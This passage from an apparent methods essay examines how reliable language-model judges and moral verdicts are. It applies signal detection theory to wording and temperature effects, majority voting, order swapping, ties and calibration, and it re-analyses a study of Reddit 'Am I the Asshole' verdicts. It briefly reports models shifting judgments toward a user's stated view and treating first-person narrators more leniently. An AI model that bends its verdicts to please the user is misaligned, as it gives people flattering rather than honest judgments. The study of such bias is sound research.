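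Accuracy changed as signal detection theory predicts. On other benchmarks, it rose by up to six points where a model had started out too reluctant, and usually fell or stayed about the same where it had been too willing. Training instead on the correct answers raised accuracy on FLIPACT by 17 to 24 points. This brought the criterion close to zero and also increased sensitivity, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

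### Stated base rates

Another way to test the separation is to tell a model how common each answer is. This should change how readily it gives that answer but not how well it tells cases apart. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. The criterion moved toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both percentages.

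Only 14 comparisons were free of this kind of saturation. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three, with an average change in d′ of 0.10, so the separation held well but not perfectly. Reversing the order of the options also mainly affected the criterion, which changed by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.16 for d′. The untrained version of OLMo 2 called 89% of short chat messages AI-written in one order and none in the other.

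Unlike the order of the options, a base rate is relevant evidence, so some shift is reasonable. By Bayes' rule, raising the base rate from 20% to 80% should add 2.77 to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The models shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount before assistant training, but five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount afterwards. A shift in the right direction can therefore still reflect bias if it is too large.

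### Temperature

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that changing the temperature moved sensitivity as well as the criterion. Three small models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, in 168,000 trials total. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence that it was correct, and measured sensitivity as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has more evidence behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one.

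For the base version of Llama 3, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the AUC from 0.75 to 0.86 and moved c from −2.51 to −1.43, but the share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The AUC rose without the model learning anything, because temperature changes which answer the model writes, and the probabilities of right and wrong answers were further apart at high temperatures. In an experiment on human perception, by contrast, the stimulus stays the same when the observer becomes more cautious.

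When a model chooses between two fixed verdicts without reasoning first, temperature multiplies the transition width and leaves the 50% point unchanged. But d′ and c can still change. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of saying "yes" to every "yes" case and a 5% chance of saying "yes" to every "no" case. Doubling the temperature leaves the first probability at 50% and raises the second to 19%. As a result, d′ falls from 1.64 to 0.89 and c from 0.82 to 0.44, although the boundary has not moved. Comparing fitted 50% points is therefore safer than comparing values of c when an edit may have added noise.

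Cacioli also found that the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones, whereas the simple formulas assume equal variation. When the variation is unequal, moving the criterion can change d′ even if the model is no better at telling cases apart. This happened when Dong and colleagues tested the distilled Qwen3-8B on a benchmark called QuestBench. Its d′ rose by 0.72, but its AUC, which does not depend on the criterion, fell by 0.01.

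In Cacioli's two assistant models, a prompt to be cautious barely moved the criterion. But it lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25 and caused refusals on roughly one question in ten.

### Whether the boundary itself stays put

All these measurements depend on the model having a reasonably stable boundary. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) mapped one completely by asking Llama 3.3 70B whether a person's income was above $50,000 for all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. They then repeated this with 50 rewordings of the prompt at temperature one. The predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, as the fragility explanation predicts.

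The study mainly tested whether models can identify their own decision boundaries. The researchers asked each model for the smallest change to a person's details that would reverse its prediction, then checked its prediction for the changed details. On the income task, only 36% of the suggested changes worked on average, and most of the failures were too small to cross the boundary. For Llama, 91.4% of the failed suggestions also failed under all 50 rewordings, so an unstable boundary was not the main reason for the failures. Asking a model how close a case is to the boundary may therefore be a poor way to measure the case's margin.

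The narrow band does not rule out a small bias from wording. Each wording might have a sharp boundary in a slightly different place, or all of them might share one blurred boundary. Fitting a separate curve to each wording would distinguish these cases.

Dong and colleagues tested five rephrasings of the FLIPACT question. Replacing "a wise choice" with "makes sense" lowered the crossing point by a median of 0.87 across 16 models, and the other four rephrasings lowered it by 0.08 to 0.63. The boundaries moved in a consistent direction but stayed on the same side of zero, with at least 15 of the 16 models remaining reluctant under each rephrasing. The shift may be a reasonable response to the wording, since an action can make sense without being wise.

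Agreement rates cannot reveal such shifts. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. When the prompt was reworded in three ways, 84% to 89% of the labels stayed the same. On the more detailed scale of exposure, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one level of their original label. Most of the changes were therefore small, but they could have gone equally in both directions or mostly in one.

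A model's output can be consistent across reruns and still depend on the prompt's wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected important genes from the same experimental results. Two similar prompts produced different selections, even though each gave highly stable results when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference in selections may have been justified, but random variation between runs could not explain it.

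## Averaging, order balancing and tie options as tests

Repeating a prompt can make its results steadier without removing the effect of its wording. Other common remedies for unstable verdicts also address only some causes, so whether a remedy works is evidence about the cause of the instability.

### What a majority vote does

Suppose the sound verdict is that Anna need not pay, and the model gives it with probability p in each run. The probability that a majority of 15 independent runs gives it is

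P = Σ C(15, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to k = 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 15. If p is 0.6, P is 79%. If an irrelevant sentence pushes the model toward Ben and lowers p to 0.4, P is only 21%, and adding more runs lowers it further. Voting removes noise, but it hardens a bias that has carried the case across the decision boundary. A push that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7 does little harm, because the majority still gives the sound verdict 95% of the time.

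Voting can also make a push easier to detect. If adding the sentence lowers p from 0.6 to 0.4, single runs with and without it give different verdicts 52% of the time. If the sentence had no effect, they would still differ 48% of the time because of noise. With majority votes over 15 runs, these figures become 66% and 34%.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, calculates how majority voting changes accuracy across a set of items. If a model answers an item correctly with probability q, taking the majority of three votes changes that probability by q(1 − q)(2q − 1). The change is positive when q is above one half, negative when it is below, and close to zero when q is near 0 or 1. Averaged over the set, the change is at most half the rate at which two runs disagree.

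Liu tested this on yes/no questions, such as whether two questions mean the same thing. Raising Llama 3.1 8B's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made single runs less accurate, but the accuracy gain from voting over five runs rose from −0.06 to +2.57 percentage points. The higher temperature had added noise, and voting removed some of it. For Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2, two runs disagreed on only about 0.6% of one set of questions, so voting over three runs could change its accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

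*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that some errors by language model judges are noise of this kind. The majority rating from three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run did on average. Turning off random sampling made the ratings repeatable but lowered accuracy.

### Errors that voting leaves behind

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, choose the better of two answers. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If each vote had a 46.3% chance of being right on every pair, using five votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43%. Instead, the model was reliably right on some pairs and reliably wrong on others.

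Errors in repeated runs were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for judges from another family, MiniMax. By a standard formula, K votes with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 at a correlation of 0.95 and 1.3 at 0.7. The runs can still be independent draws for any one pair, since their errors are correlated across pairs because all runs include the same easy and hard cases.

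With more than two options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) looked at questions where one wrong answer received more votes than the right one across 20 runs. The wrong runs tended to share one answer, and on many questions they all did. Shen and Yao call this a model-specific bias. Selecting questions this way somewhat exaggerates the agreement, because it leaves out questions where the wrong votes were too divided to beat the right answer.

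An error can persist after voting without systematic bias, either because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because the wording has an effect specific to that question.

### Runs, paraphrases and opposed forms

What an average removes depends on what varies between the answers:

| Averaged over | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | Random variation between runs | Every effect of the prompt, including any push |
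| Paraphrases | Run variation and effects peculiar to one wording | Whatever the paraphrases share, such as the order of the options or the green bicycle |
| Opposed forms, such as both orders of two options | A push that reverses when the form does | A push that is the same in both forms, and much of the noise if each form is run once |

*Prompt Fairness* (2025) recommends a majority vote over paraphrases, so that the answer depends less on the writing style of the user's social group. In one of Liu's tests, the wording changed at random on every call, and three votes raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points. But the temperature was 2.0, so part of that gain came from averaging out the randomness of sampling. Comparing the result with a vote over three runs of a single wording would show how much the paraphrases added.

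For multiple-choice questions, *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an equivalent of the mirrored pair, in which an option's score is averaged over every possible order. This takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. The average is independent of order by construction, so the useful evidence about the original instability is how far and in which direction the scores moved between orders, rather than the stability of the average.

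Swapping the order also adds a second run, which reduces noise, so the matched control is two runs in the same order. If this control improves the verdicts as much as running each order once, the gain came from reducing noise.

### Recording a disagreement as a tie

Developers often use a simpler form of order balancing. They show a judge two answers in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same, and record a tie otherwise. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule on five judges. On ordinary chatbot answers, the rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

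The loss comes largely from the scoring. An order-dependent verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single run gets about half of such pairs right, whereas a tie counts as wrong. If 15% of the pairs are order-dependent, recording them as ties lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, the amount Gemini 2.5 Pro lost. These pairs were clear to people, so an order-dependent verdict does not show that two answers are nearly equal in quality.

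Averaging the probabilities instead of the verdicts, as with the mirrored questions about Anna, avoids some of these ties. Probabilities of 90% and 40% for the same answer give opposite verdicts, but their average is 65%, which gives a verdict for that answer.

### Letting the judge call a tie

A judge that is allowed to call ties has two decision boundaries instead of one. Suppose its preference for summary A over summary B is 0.3 and its pull toward the first slot is 0.4. A scores +0.7 when it comes first and −0.1 when it comes second, so a judge that has to choose picks the first slot both times. If the judge calls a tie for any score between −0.5 and +0.5, it picks A when A comes first and calls a tie when A comes second. With a pull of 2, the scores would be +2.3 and −1.7, and the judge would pick the first slot both times even with ties allowed.

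Reversals that persist when ties are allowed therefore suggest a strong bias, while those that become ties were close decisions. A weak bias may still have contributed to those reversals, because it can change a forced choice while leaving the score within the range for a tie.

Zarei and colleagues ran this test on the news summaries for which 24% to 53% of forced choices had depended on order. Each of the four judges compared 1,200 pairs in each prompt layout. The table shows the results for the article-first layout as percentages of all pairs.

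| Judge | Same slot twice, forced choice | Same slot twice, ties allowed | Same summary twice, forced choice | Same summary twice, ties allowed | Tie in one order | Tie in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 27 | 13 | 73 | 48 | 26 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25 | 14 | 75 | 53 | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 24 | 72 | 57 | 14 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53 | 70 | 47 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

With a tie option, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell by about half and its consistent choices by about a third, so ties mainly replaced verdicts that depended on order. GPT-OSS-120b showed the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini's reversals fell proportionally less than its consistent choices. With the summaries first, its reversals fell only from 46% to 42%, which suggests systematic bias.

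Rerun noise supports this reading. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b switched winners in 11% to 15% of the cases where they picked one both times. GPT-4o-mini did so in at most 3%. The noisier judges were also the ones whose reversals tended to become ties. Summaries that judges called equal in both orders were somewhat more alike in meaning (average similarity 0.893) than those on which they picked a winner (0.865).

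DeepSeek called a tie on only one of its 1,200 pairs with the article first, and on none with the summaries first, so its persistent reversals may reflect only a tendency to avoid ties. The better evidence of systematic bias is that its reversals overwhelmingly favoured the first slot in this layout. Offering ties strengthened this preference, raising the first slot's share of verdicts from 75.6% to 84.5%. The tie option is therefore also a perturbation, and can shift verdicts from one original answer to the other.

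Allowing ties also increased the total number of pairs with order-dependent results in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. A tie option creates two decision boundaries instead of one, which helps explain the increase. A summary with a preference of 0.7 and the same pull of 0.4 scores +1.1 in one order and +0.3 in the other. If forced to choose, the judge picks it both times, but with ties allowed, the judge picks it in the first order and declares a tie in the second.

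Zarei and colleagues made the judges more consistent by also having them write an assessment of each summary first and then compare the summaries on four separate criteria. This combination reduced order-dependent results by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without ties or written assessments. Much of the consistency came from abstaining, as judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Removing most of the close calls did not remove GPT-4o-mini's position bias, since it still chose the same slot twice in 42% to 51% of the comparisons where it picked a winner in both orders.

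### Ties that erase real differences

A judge can also become consistent by ignoring differences that matter. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied the tendency to prefer answers that display sources. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations.

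One study distinguishes three meanings of a tie. If the answers have the same content, a tie is correct. If one is only slightly more specific and people also see little difference, a tie is a reasonable expression of uncertainty. But if people clearly prefer one answer, a tie loses information. To test for such losses, the study used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the answer that included citations omitted or weakened a step in its reasoning. Both human annotators preferred the answer with complete reasoning in 91 of the pairs.

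Under the strictest instruction, the worse answer with citations never won, but GPT-5.5 also chose the complete answer less often (2%), as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 (11%). This happened partly because the instruction told judges to call a tie when the answers differed only in such details. A milder instruction is a better test because it explicitly allowed completeness to break a tie. Under that instruction, Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of these comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21%.

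The reported drops imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude had always chosen the complete answer before the stricter instructions. Yet on pairs with only a slight difference in quality, GPT-5.5 had chosen the worse answer with citations 50.5% of the time. The bias toward citations was strong enough to decide close pairs but not to overcome a clear gap in quality, as a combination of bias and small margins predicts. The strict instruction, used to remove this bias, also eliminated sound verdicts that the bias had not affected.

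Zhao and colleagues recovered at least 96.5% of the choices for the complete answer with a two-step method. The model first rewrites both answers as plain records without citations, then compares the records. The method costs five to six times as much as a single judgment. The model also notes any missing support during the first step, so it may already be doing part of the judging there.

Ties can hide a preference even without such instructions. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges rate answers from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each rating. On one benchmark, the most probable ratings were tied for 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Comparing the probability-weighted average ratings on those tied pairs gave accuracies of 72% and 69%, respectively, against the 50% expected from guessing. Where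 probabilities are available, they measure closeness better than ties do.

### Correcting a constant preference

Calibration estimates a model's preference for an answer and corrects for it. Contextual calibration, an early method from 2021, replaces the question with a content-free input such as "N/A" and measures the probability the model gives each answer. It then divides the answer probabilities for real questions by these values (*RBCorr*, 2026).

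Suppose a model gives "Anna should pay" a probability of 65%, but gives that verdict 70% when the account of the dispute is replaced with "N/A". The log-odds are 0.62 and 0.85. Subtracting the second from the first gives corrected log-odds of −0.23, or a probability of 44%, so the verdict changes to "need not pay".

*TriCalRAG* (2026) describes a later method, batch calibration, which estimates the preference from the average prediction over a set of real questions. This can go wrong if one answer really is correct more often. If lenders deserve to win 900 of 1,000 disputes, moving the decision boundary to the average score would overturn many sound verdicts. The "N/A" method avoids this problem but assumes that the preference is the same for an empty account as for a real one.

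*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that five calibration methods differ only in where they put the decision boundary. All of them give the positive answer when its log-odds exceed a cut-off, so they can correct a constant preference for one answer but cannot restore missing information. In nine of the conditions tested, the log-odds contained no information about the question once the constant preference had been removed. In eight of these, none of the methods could repair the answers.

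Calibration can therefore test for a bias shared across items, as the correction for irrelevant text did with the picture questions. Flips that remain after calibration are more likely to come from noise or effects specific to individual items. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) corrects each order of the answer labels separately and then counts the remaining flips.

When several biases act together, researchers can include a term for each in a statistical model. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, did this for a chatbot benchmark because collecting more comparisons narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias. They estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer gained 0.163 in log-odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. But longer answers may sometimes be better, in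 which case the correction removes some credit they deserve.

### Remedies that change several things

A remedy can reduce noise, weaken bias and widen margins at once. Soumik combined order swapping with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, compared with 58.8% for swapping alone. Ties fell from 32.8% with swapping alone to 12.5% with the combined method, so the new prompt evidently made the verdicts less dependent on order. The position bias may have weakened, or the judge may have formed clearer preferences that the same bias could no longer overturn. Scoring each answer separately, before and after the prompt change, would help distinguish these possibilities.

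Asking different models instead of rerunning one removes some shared errors, but accuracy may rise only because the added models are better. When Shen and Yao consulted three other models on questions where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had changed its answer while reasoning, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 59% to 66%. At least one of the three was far larger, with 70 billion parameters. Different models can also share a bias. Yang and colleagues found that juries drawn from several model families were less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors had been independent.

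## One study examined in full: verdicts on 2,939 everyday conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of quarrels on Reddit contains evidence for both explanations. It leaves some questions open because they recorded verdicts but not probabilities. However, they published enough counts for readers to check several of their conclusions.

People posted the 2,939 disputes to the forum r/AmItheAsshole between January and March 2025. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged the originals and the rewrites. Of their 129,156 verdicts on the rewrites, 12.4% differed from the same model's verdict on the original.

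The five possible verdicts were "narrator at fault," "other party at fault," "everyone at fault," "no one at fault," and "more information needed." These don't fit on a single scale because they combine a judgment of the narrator with a judgment of the other party. To measure direction, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used only the judgment of the narrator. They counted "narrator at fault" and "everyone at fault" as blaming the narrator, and "other party at fault" and "no one at fault" as clearing the narrator. By this measure, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest changed only the verdict on the other party.

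### Harmless edits

Three of the edits, including one that added an irrelevant sentence, were meant to be harmless. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the resulting flips were largely within the noise floor. The table gives the percentages for each model. The first column shows how often three runs failed to agree, and the second uses that figure to estimate how often two runs would differ. When one of three runs disagrees with the others, two of the three possible pairs differ, so the second figure should be about two thirds of the first.

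| Model | Three runs of the original not unanimous | Two runs differ (estimate) | Flips, harmless edits | Flips, point of view | Flips, persuasive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |

Harmless edits flipped no more of DeepSeek's verdicts than a rerun would, but they flipped nearly three times as many of GPT-4.1's. The researchers' conclusion therefore holds for some models but not for all four.

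They also describe these flips as largely symmetrical, but their appendix suggests otherwise. It counts the flips in each direction for all the edits together and for every group except the harmless ones. Subtracting leaves 490 harmless edits that cleared the narrator and 239 that blamed the narrator. (The appendix seems to omit about a thousand flips overall, perhaps those involving "not enough information", so the true split may differ somewhat.)

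If the flips were independent, a two-to-one split would be too uneven to be chance. They aren't quite independent, because the same dispute can flip under several edits and in several models. Even if the split isn't chance, it may not be systematic bias. The edited verdicts are noisier than the originals, so if weak verdicts were concentrated on one side, the added noise could flip more verdicts away from that side than toward it. When the researchers reran unedited posts, 20 flips cleared the narrator and 15 blamed the narrator, which is too few to distinguish an even split from a two-to-one split.

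### Uncertain disputes

The main evidence for fragility comes from disputes that the researchers ran 15 times without any edit. They measured each model's uncertainty by the entropy of its verdicts, which is 0 when every run agrees and rises as the verdicts spread out. They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. Using run 1 for both would have inflated the correlation, because an unusual first verdict would have raised both the entropy and the flip rate. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

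The predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. Much of that rise would probably have occurred without any edits. If an entropy of 1 means that all five verdicts are equally likely, 0.4 corresponds to a dispute that gets one verdict about 65% of the time and another about 35%. Two runs on the same unedited text would then give different verdicts about 45% of the time, the middle of the range for edited texts. At an entropy of 0.05, they would differ only about 3% of the time.

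Verdicts on uncertain disputes flipped more often, as fragility predicts, but the edits themselves had the clearest effect on disputes that looked settled. Changing those verdicts requires fairly large shifts, either in a common direction or specific to each story.

### The most fragile verdict

"No one at fault" verdicts flipped 54.0% of the time, "everyone at fault" 50.6%, "narrator at fault" 29.8% and "other party at fault" 8.9%. These can't be rates for the whole study. "Other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so even if all the others had flipped at the lowest of their three rates, 29.8%, the overall rate would have been about 18%, not 12.4%.

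Elsewhere, van Nuenen and Sachdeva give a rate of 30.2% for "no one at fault", which fits the overall rate better. The higher figures may come from the disputes they ran 15 times, where flips were more common even when the model was nearly certain. "No one at fault" is the most fragile verdict in those figures, but 54.0% is probably too high as a general flip rate.

When verdicts flipped, most became "other party at fault". The researchers attribute this to that verdict being common, and conclude that the rarer verdicts are fragile because those disputes are morally ambiguous. But rarity alone can raise a flip rate, because the same number of flips is a larger share of a rarer verdict. Showing that a verdict is unusually weak would require the margins, or at least the number of flips into it as well as out of it. Changes in point of view increased the totals for "no one at fault" and "everyone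 at fault", so the two most fragile verdicts gained more cases than they lost under those edits.

In disputes where at least one model flipped, average agreement between models rose by 1.8 percentage points after the edits. The researchers suggest that edits often pulled an outlying model toward the usual verdict, though regression to the mean could explain the increase on its own.

### Point of view, or a different question

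The two rewrites grouped as changes in point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than reruns would. One put the story in the third person and flipped 27.3%. The other kept the first person but removed references to Reddit and changed the closing question to a plain one, such as "Am I at fault?", and it still flipped 21.3%. Most of the effect therefore seems to have little to do with who tells the story, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's voice as morally relevant.

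The answer options may explain more of it. The appendix lists different judging prompts for the original posts, the first-person rewrites and the third-person rewrites. The original prompt uses the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while the others use labels such as "At_Fault" and "Everyone_At_Fault". If the researchers paired each version with the prompt of the same name, they changed the prompt along with the story. They remark that third-person narration produced nearly the same pattern of instability as a change in the task's format, which would be unsurprising if the third-person condition also changed the format. A matched control would use the new labels to judge the original posts.

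Some rewrites also changed the evidence. In one post, the narrator says an ex gave them a gaming chair because they needed one and, after the breakup, told them to keep it. The third-person version, as printed, leaves out the need and the timing. The timing matters if the quarrel is about who owns the chair.

The two people who checked 100 edits of all kinds agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But one noticed unintended changes in 19 edits and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they flagged only one edit in common. Such small changes are evidently easy to miss.

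In this group, verdicts flipped to blaming the narrator more often (1,852) than to clearing the narrator (1,254). Perhaps models are kinder to someone who is speaking to them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on 200 posts from the same forum, each with a top comment that blamed the poster. Models responded freely to a first-person and a third-person version of each post, and another model decided which answer found less fault with the poster. A score of 0.5 means that models were equally lenient with both versions, and a higher score means that they were more lenient with the first-person version.

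GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. For the three newer models, speaking in the first person gave the poster no advantage. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so many judgments could have changed even where the score is near 0.5. Isley and colleagues also used newer models than van Nuenen and Sachdeva, so the different results may reflect the models as well as the answer format. The high flip rate in the earlier study is real, but testing whether narrative voice explains it requires holding the labels constant.

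### Self-criticism and self-defence

Six edits each added a sentence meant to persuade the model. In three of them, the narrator expressed guilt, reported that other people disapproved, or admitted to often behaving this way. In the other three, the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, reported that friends approved, or said the other person always acted like this.

The self-critical sentences led to 1,931 flips against the narrator and 601 in the narrator's favour. Surprisingly, the self-defending sentences also led to more blame, with 1,404 flips against the narrator and 938 in favour. The harmless edits are a reasonable matched control because the researchers produced and judged them in the same way. Those edits shifted verdicts towards less blame, so noise does not easily explain the increase.

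The two groups can be treated roughly as opposites. Each covers about 35,000 verdicts, so the net shift toward blame was 3.8 percentage points for self-criticism and 1.3 for self-defence. Half the difference, about 1.2 points, estimates the effect of which side the sentence supported. Half the sum, about 2.5 points, estimates the effect of adding either kind of sentence, which is about twice as large.

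The effect depended on which sentence was added. Reports that other people thought the narrator was wrong had the largest effect, raising the share of "narrator at fault" verdicts by 4.3 percentage points. Claims of innocence raised it by 1.9. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. That would fit the numbers, but the edits often did more than add a claim of innocence. The rewriting model was told to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence, and in one example it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Someone who shows no remorse may reasonably get a harsher verdict, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing remorse from that of adding self-defence.

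The backfiring may also depend on whether the user is defending something they have already done or something they plan to do. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Tennant, Henke and colleagues had simulated users say whether they thought they should take some future action. The models shifted toward the user's view, by up to 6.5% on average. The two studies also used different models, which may have contributed to the different results.

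### The caffeinated tea

The researchers' main example is a man who questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea. Three of the four models switched from "no one at fault" to blaming him when a claim of innocence replaced his closing question.

His case was probably close to the decision boundary. It produced 26 flips, and if these come from the 11 edits judged by four models, more than half of the 44 verdicts changed. Of the 26 flips, 24 changed whether he was to blame. All 24 went against him, but this is weak evidence of bias because every model had originally cleared him, so a change in blame could only go against him.

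A set this large would contain some cases like this one by chance, though the researchers call it representative. Claims of innocence flipped 11.0% of verdicts overall. Even if the four models changed their verdicts independently at that rate, at least three would do so on about 14 of the 2,939 disputes.

The models' explanations don't settle the matter either. Claude called the man "paternalistic", and DeepSeek wrote he had failed to respect his girlfriend's autonomy. Both criticisms apply equally to the original post, in which he did the same thing.

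The edit removed a question and added an assertion. To find out which mattered, researchers could run four versions of the post many times each: the original, one without the closing question, one that ends with the claim of innocence instead, and one that ends with an admission of guilt instead. If removing the question alone produced as much blame as replacing it with the claim of innocence, the self-defence would not be the cause. If the claim and the admission both increased blame compared with the version without the question, the increase would look more like a general effect of adding a persuasive sentence.

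### The format of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, they also tried three other formats:

- asking for the explanation first
- moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions
- giving the model only the story and having another model infer a verdict from its advice

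On the 100 unedited posts in the sample, the first two changes flipped 22.8% and 22.5% of verdicts, and removing the instructions flipped 55.0%. Across the whole sample, 1,715 flips cleared the narrator and 395 blamed the narrator, a ratio of 4.3 to 1.

The result for free advice is the hardest to interpret. Two people who classified a sample of the answers agreed with each other 67.8% of the time, but the classifying model's labels matched theirs only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. The classifying model did much better when it only had to identify whether an answer blamed the narrator. However, 21.0% of the answers to unedited posts contained no verdict, and gentle advice doesn't necessarily mean that an answer favors the narrator. When Isley and colleagues had blunt human comments rewritten more sympathetically, 97.9% kept the same verdict. Without the free advice, 940 flips still cleared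 the narrator and 295 blamed the narrator, a ratio of 3.2 to 1.

The sampling may have increased this imbalance. The researchers sorted posts by the verdict one model gave in a single run, then took equal numbers from each of four verdicts. Half the sampled posts had therefore initially received a verdict that blamed the narrator, which is far more than usual. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025) that the forum's own verdict was "narrator at fault" for 17% of 10,826 posts and "everyone at fault" for about 2%. A format that favours narrators can clear more of them when more start out blamed, so the ratio would probably be less extreme for ordinary posts.

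Sorting by a single run of one model also allows regression to the mean, since some of that model's blaming verdicts were chance results. Suppose it had blamed the narrator in 600 posts, 10% of those verdicts were due to chance, and all 60 reversed under each of the three new formats. That would make 180 flips, compared with a net drift of 1,320. This kind of regression would not affect the other three models, because their verdicts were not used in the sorting. Sampling can account for part of the drift but not most of it.

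Verdicts against narrators mostly survived small edits but often changed with the format. In the main study, harmless edits and persuasive sentences each flipped only about 9% of "narrator at fault" verdicts. In the format experiment, 80.0% of such verdicts changed under at least one format, compared with 40.5% of "other party at fault" verdicts. The format sample may contain weaker verdicts than the full study, and three new formats give each verdict three chances to change. Still, the gap between 9% and 80.0% is large, which suggests that the verdicts against narrators were not simply weak and that the format shifts them in a way most small edits do not.

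### The format as a tie-breaker

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the format as a hidden tie-breaker that settles ambiguous disputes in the narrator's favour. This description combines fragility and bias, because a small bias decides a verdict only when the case is already close. It fits the "no one at fault" verdicts, 82.8% of which changed under at least one format. It fits the equally changeable "narrator at fault" verdicts less well, because most of them had stayed the same after small edits to the story, so the format seems to do more than break ties in those cases.

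The formats also shifted verdicts in different directions on whether to blame one party or spread the blame. Asking for the explanation first lowered the share of verdicts that blamed exactly one party from 71.0% to 67.2%, and moving the instructions to the system prompt raised it to 78.8%.

The drift toward clearing narrators also depends on which format is the reference. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when using the usual format, which asks for the verdict first. This was more than with any other format, so one could equally say that asking for the verdict first pushes models toward blame. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (2025) found that five models were more lenient than people on 847 posts from the forum, so the extra blame might bring some models closer to human opinion, but that would not make the verdict-first format neutral.

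Newer models show a similar contrast between content and presentation. Tennant and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models ignored irrelevant remarks, but changed between 13% and 22% of their judgments when the arguments for and against an action came in a different order. They ran each condition with a single random seed, so some of those changes may be random variation between runs.

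### Whether reasoning helps

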